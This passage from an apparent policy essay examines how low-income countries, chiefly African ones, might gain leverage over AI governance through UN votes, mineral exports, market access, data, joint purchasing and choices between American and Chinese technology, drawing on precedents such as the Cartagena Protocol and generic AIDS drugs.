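The 25 low-income countries make up about 13 percent of the UN's members, so they need allies to win a vote. In November 2023, African governments led a proposal to negotiate a tax convention at the UN and won a committee vote by 125 to 48, although most rich countries opposed it. The vote moved the talks to the UN, where poor countries can outvote rich ones, but the United States still left the talks.

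A UN agreement can work without the main exporting country if importing countries enforce it. In the 1990s, the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher led a large group of developing countries in negotiating the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. The protocol lets a country demand a risk assessment before accepting modified seeds for planting. The United States never joined, but American seed companies still have to follow the rules of countries that did.

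An AI agreement could similarly let each country demand test results before its banks, hospitals or ministries use a powerful model. It would be harder to enforce than rules on seeds, because people can use a model over the internet without it passing through customs. It also wouldn't protect Malawi from a virus designed with AI in another country.

Votes at the UN are also open to outside pressure. The World Bank notes that countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol early, while those closer to the United States ratified it late or not at all. A government that needs American tariff cuts may therefore hesitate to support an AI treaty that the US government does not favor, even without being threatened.

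### Do minerals give poor countries power?

Africa has about 30 percent of the world's reserves of the minerals needed for clean energy (Burger, 2026, *SADC can be a testing ground for turning African minerals into development*). AI companies need some of the same minerals, so Congo could in theory refuse to sell copper and cobalt unless it got better terms for using AI.

A threat by Congo to stop exporting copper would be weak. In the earlier data center example, copper made up 0.8 percent of the cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by less than 1 percent. But Congo's government would lose revenue as soon as exports stopped. Congo also sells mainly to refiners and traders, many of them Chinese, who are several steps removed from an American AI company.

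China has had much more success because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. After China tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025, the United States agreed to suspend some of its own new export restrictions for a year, and China suspended several of its controls in return. The World Bank concludes that mining rarely gives a country bargaining power unless it can also process what it mines.

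Congo's minerals got its president a hearing in Washington, but he used it to seek help with a war, which was understandably more urgent than AI. In 2025, Congo offered American companies access to its mines while asking the United States for help against rebels backed by Rwanda. That December, the United States signed a minerals partnership with Congo and hosted the signing of a peace deal between Congo and Rwanda, but the rebels captured another city within days.

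African governments might do better by selling their minerals together. Zambia's president is promoting an Africa-wide minerals exchange, according to Miningmx's *Zambia pushes pan-African minerals exchange* (2026). Buyers are also trying to organize. Miningmx's *G7 divided on US proposal for critical minerals price floor* (2026) reports that G7 governments have discussed a trading bloc with minimum prices, but the talks have stalled.

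New mines won't add much bargaining power soon. McClelland (2026) reports in *Africa critical-minerals pipeline surges as output lags* that the number of African critical-mineral projects has grown by 36 percent since early 2025, but few have increased production so far.

### Markets and data

A government can also threaten to keep a company out of its market. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and privacy laws. Meta responded that it might leave Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. It would have even less to lose by leaving Malawi, which has about a tenth as many.

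Small countries have more power over AI companies when they share a rule than when each writes its own, even if none of them gets exactly the rule it wants. For example, an AI company that earned $2 million a year in Malawi would leave if meeting a local testing rule cost it $3 million a year. If 20 similar countries accepted the same test, the company would earn $40 million from them and spend $3 million, so it would stay. But if each country required its own $3 million test, the company would have to spend $60 million to earn that $40 million, and it would leave all 20.

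Governments can bargain more easily with mining companies than with AI companies because a mine can't be moved. The World Bank points out that a host government gains power once a company has built something expensive in the country. A company that sells AI over the internet may have no such assets in Malawi.

Poor countries could also bargain with their data. AI developers want to know how people speak, farm and fall ill in places where their models perform badly. But the World Bank finds that data in poor countries is often scattered across government offices and divided among many languages, so no single collection is worth much. Governments may also need money too badly to wait for better terms. In December 2025, Kenya signed a health aid agreement with the United States that included sharing health data, and a Kenyan court suspended the data transfers about a week later.

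### Acting as a group

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and 49 African countries endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, in April 2025. Neither document is binding, and most of the governments involved have little domestic AI policy to build on. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries with its own AI strategy. A diplomat from Malawi, for example, can therefore support the common African position but has few instructions about what to concede in negotiations.

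African governments have had mixed results when they acted together. In 2023, they won the African Union a permanent place in the G20, where governments of large economies discuss AI, among other subjects. But they have wanted permanent seats on the UN Security Council since 2005, and *Sierra Leone’s President Bio Leads Africa’s Push For Justice And Equity* (Office of the President of Sierra Leone, 2025) shows that they were still asking 20 years later. The G20 bid probably succeeded because existing members gave up very little by admitting the African Union, while new permanent seats with a veto would reduce the power of the five countries that can block the change.

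Requests that require little of rich countries therefore have the best chance. One such request is for better testing in local conditions, which could have revealed how badly the skin-disease app would perform in Uganda. At India's AI summit in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments to expand the evidence from such testing, and the Global Center on AI Governance wants them to do more to fulfill those commitments. Tombe and Kilungu argue in *Priorities for Africa* that African countries also need stronger regional and national policies because global rules won't be enough.

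Poor countries could also buy AI together. In 2013, Gavi, an organization that buys vaccines for poor countries, got the HPV vaccine for $4.50 a dose when it cost more than $100 in the United States. Manufacturers accepted the low price because Gavi promised large orders and its purchases didn't reduce their sales in richer countries. Donors pay for most of Gavi's vaccines, though, and nobody has offered to pay for AI on a similar scale.

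AI has similar economics, since preparing a product for a new market can cost far more than serving one more user. If it costs $10 million to adapt and test a medical assistant in Swahili, a country with 2 million users would have to pay $5 per user. Several East African countries with 20 million users between them could split the cost and pay 50 cents per user. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed a comparable arrangement for computing power, in which governments, companies and charities would create regional pools of AI chips that many countries could share.

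### What the United States offers

The United States and China both want poor countries to use their technology. More users bring down costs, and a country that builds its networks and offices around one power's AI is more likely to adopt that power's rules.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, software and services to allies. A package is convenient for a government that can't put the parts together itself. But if a ministry keeps its records on one company's cloud and trains its staff on that company's software, it may find it difficult to replace just the AI model.

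The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished systems. By the World Bank's count, the group had 14 other members in mid-2026. Only two of them, India and the Philippines, were developing countries, and neither was low-income. The other members tend to rely on the United States for defense and trade, while the United States depends much less on them as export markets.

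Customers of American AI companies can lose access because of a decision in Washington. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls (Fortune, 2026). If a hospital in Kampala had used one of them to read scans, it would have needed a replacement at once, and Uganda's government would have had no say in the export controls.

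American trade deals may also limit what a government can check. The World Bank warns that digital trade agreements increasingly let companies withhold source code and algorithms. A regulator might then be unable to find out why a lender's software rejects women more often than men. Poor countries should insist on an exception for regulators before they sign.

### What China offers

China has financed networks, data centers and other digital infrastructure in developing countries through its Digital Silk Road program since 2015. Chinese companies also release many of the best open-weight models.

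China presents itself as a defender of poor countries' interests in AI governance. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, a conference in Shanghai drew representatives from more than 100 countries and international organizations. The *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI and more help for poorer countries to build skills. These positions are popular at the UN, and China has had to give up little to hold them so far.

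Open models create less dependence than a cloud service because the developer can't take back a downloaded copy. But the copy becomes outdated, and running it still requires chips or rented computing power, which usually come from companies in one of the big powers. A country that runs a Chinese model on American chips could have trouble with both governments.

China may also restrict its models. In October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Models already public would be exempt, and new open models would get simpler licensing. Ugandan companies could therefore keep the Chinese models they have, but officials in Beijing would have more control over which new ones they could get.

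The World Bank calls the pursuit of complete "AI sovereignty" a potential development trap, because a country with its own data center would still depend on foreign chips and software. It recommends instead using several suppliers whose products work together. For a low-income country, that could be as simple as keeping its own copy of its data and making sure an open model can take over essential tasks.

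### How poor countries got cheaper AIDS drugs

In 2000, a year of AIDS drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, and drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would let it buy cheaper ones. In February 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination of three drugs for $350 a year. The companies suing South Africa faced worldwide anger and dropped their lawsuit that April.

In November 2001, African governments, Brazil, India and others got WTO members to declare that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. The declaration confirmed that a government could let manufacturers copy a patented drug without the owner's permission. It also gave the least developed countries more time before they had to protect drug patents.

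Poor countries succeeded partly because the WTO decides by consensus. The United States and Europe wanted to launch a new round of trade talks at the same meeting and needed their agreement. Indian companies could also already make the drugs, so patent owners knew that governments could buy them elsewhere.

Neither condition held during the COVID pandemic. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other protections for vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries supported them, but this time rich countries didn't need a deal, and the consensus rule let them block the proposal. In June 2022, members agreed to a much narrower measure on vaccine patents, and no country appears to have used it. Even a full suspension might not have helped quickly, since the patents alone didn't contain enough information to make the newest vaccines.

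Open-weight models could lower AI prices the way Cipla's generics lowered the price of HIV drugs. But if developers keep the best models secret, a country like Malawi will have no more power over access to them than it had over access to COVID vaccines.

Poor countries could gain more influence if rich ones decided they needed every government's cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A limit on training powerful models would also need wide support, because a company might otherwise move its data centers to a country that hadn't agreed. Malawi couldn't ask for much in return for joining because its whole grid is too small to power a large data center,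 but Ethiopia could ask for more because it has big dams.
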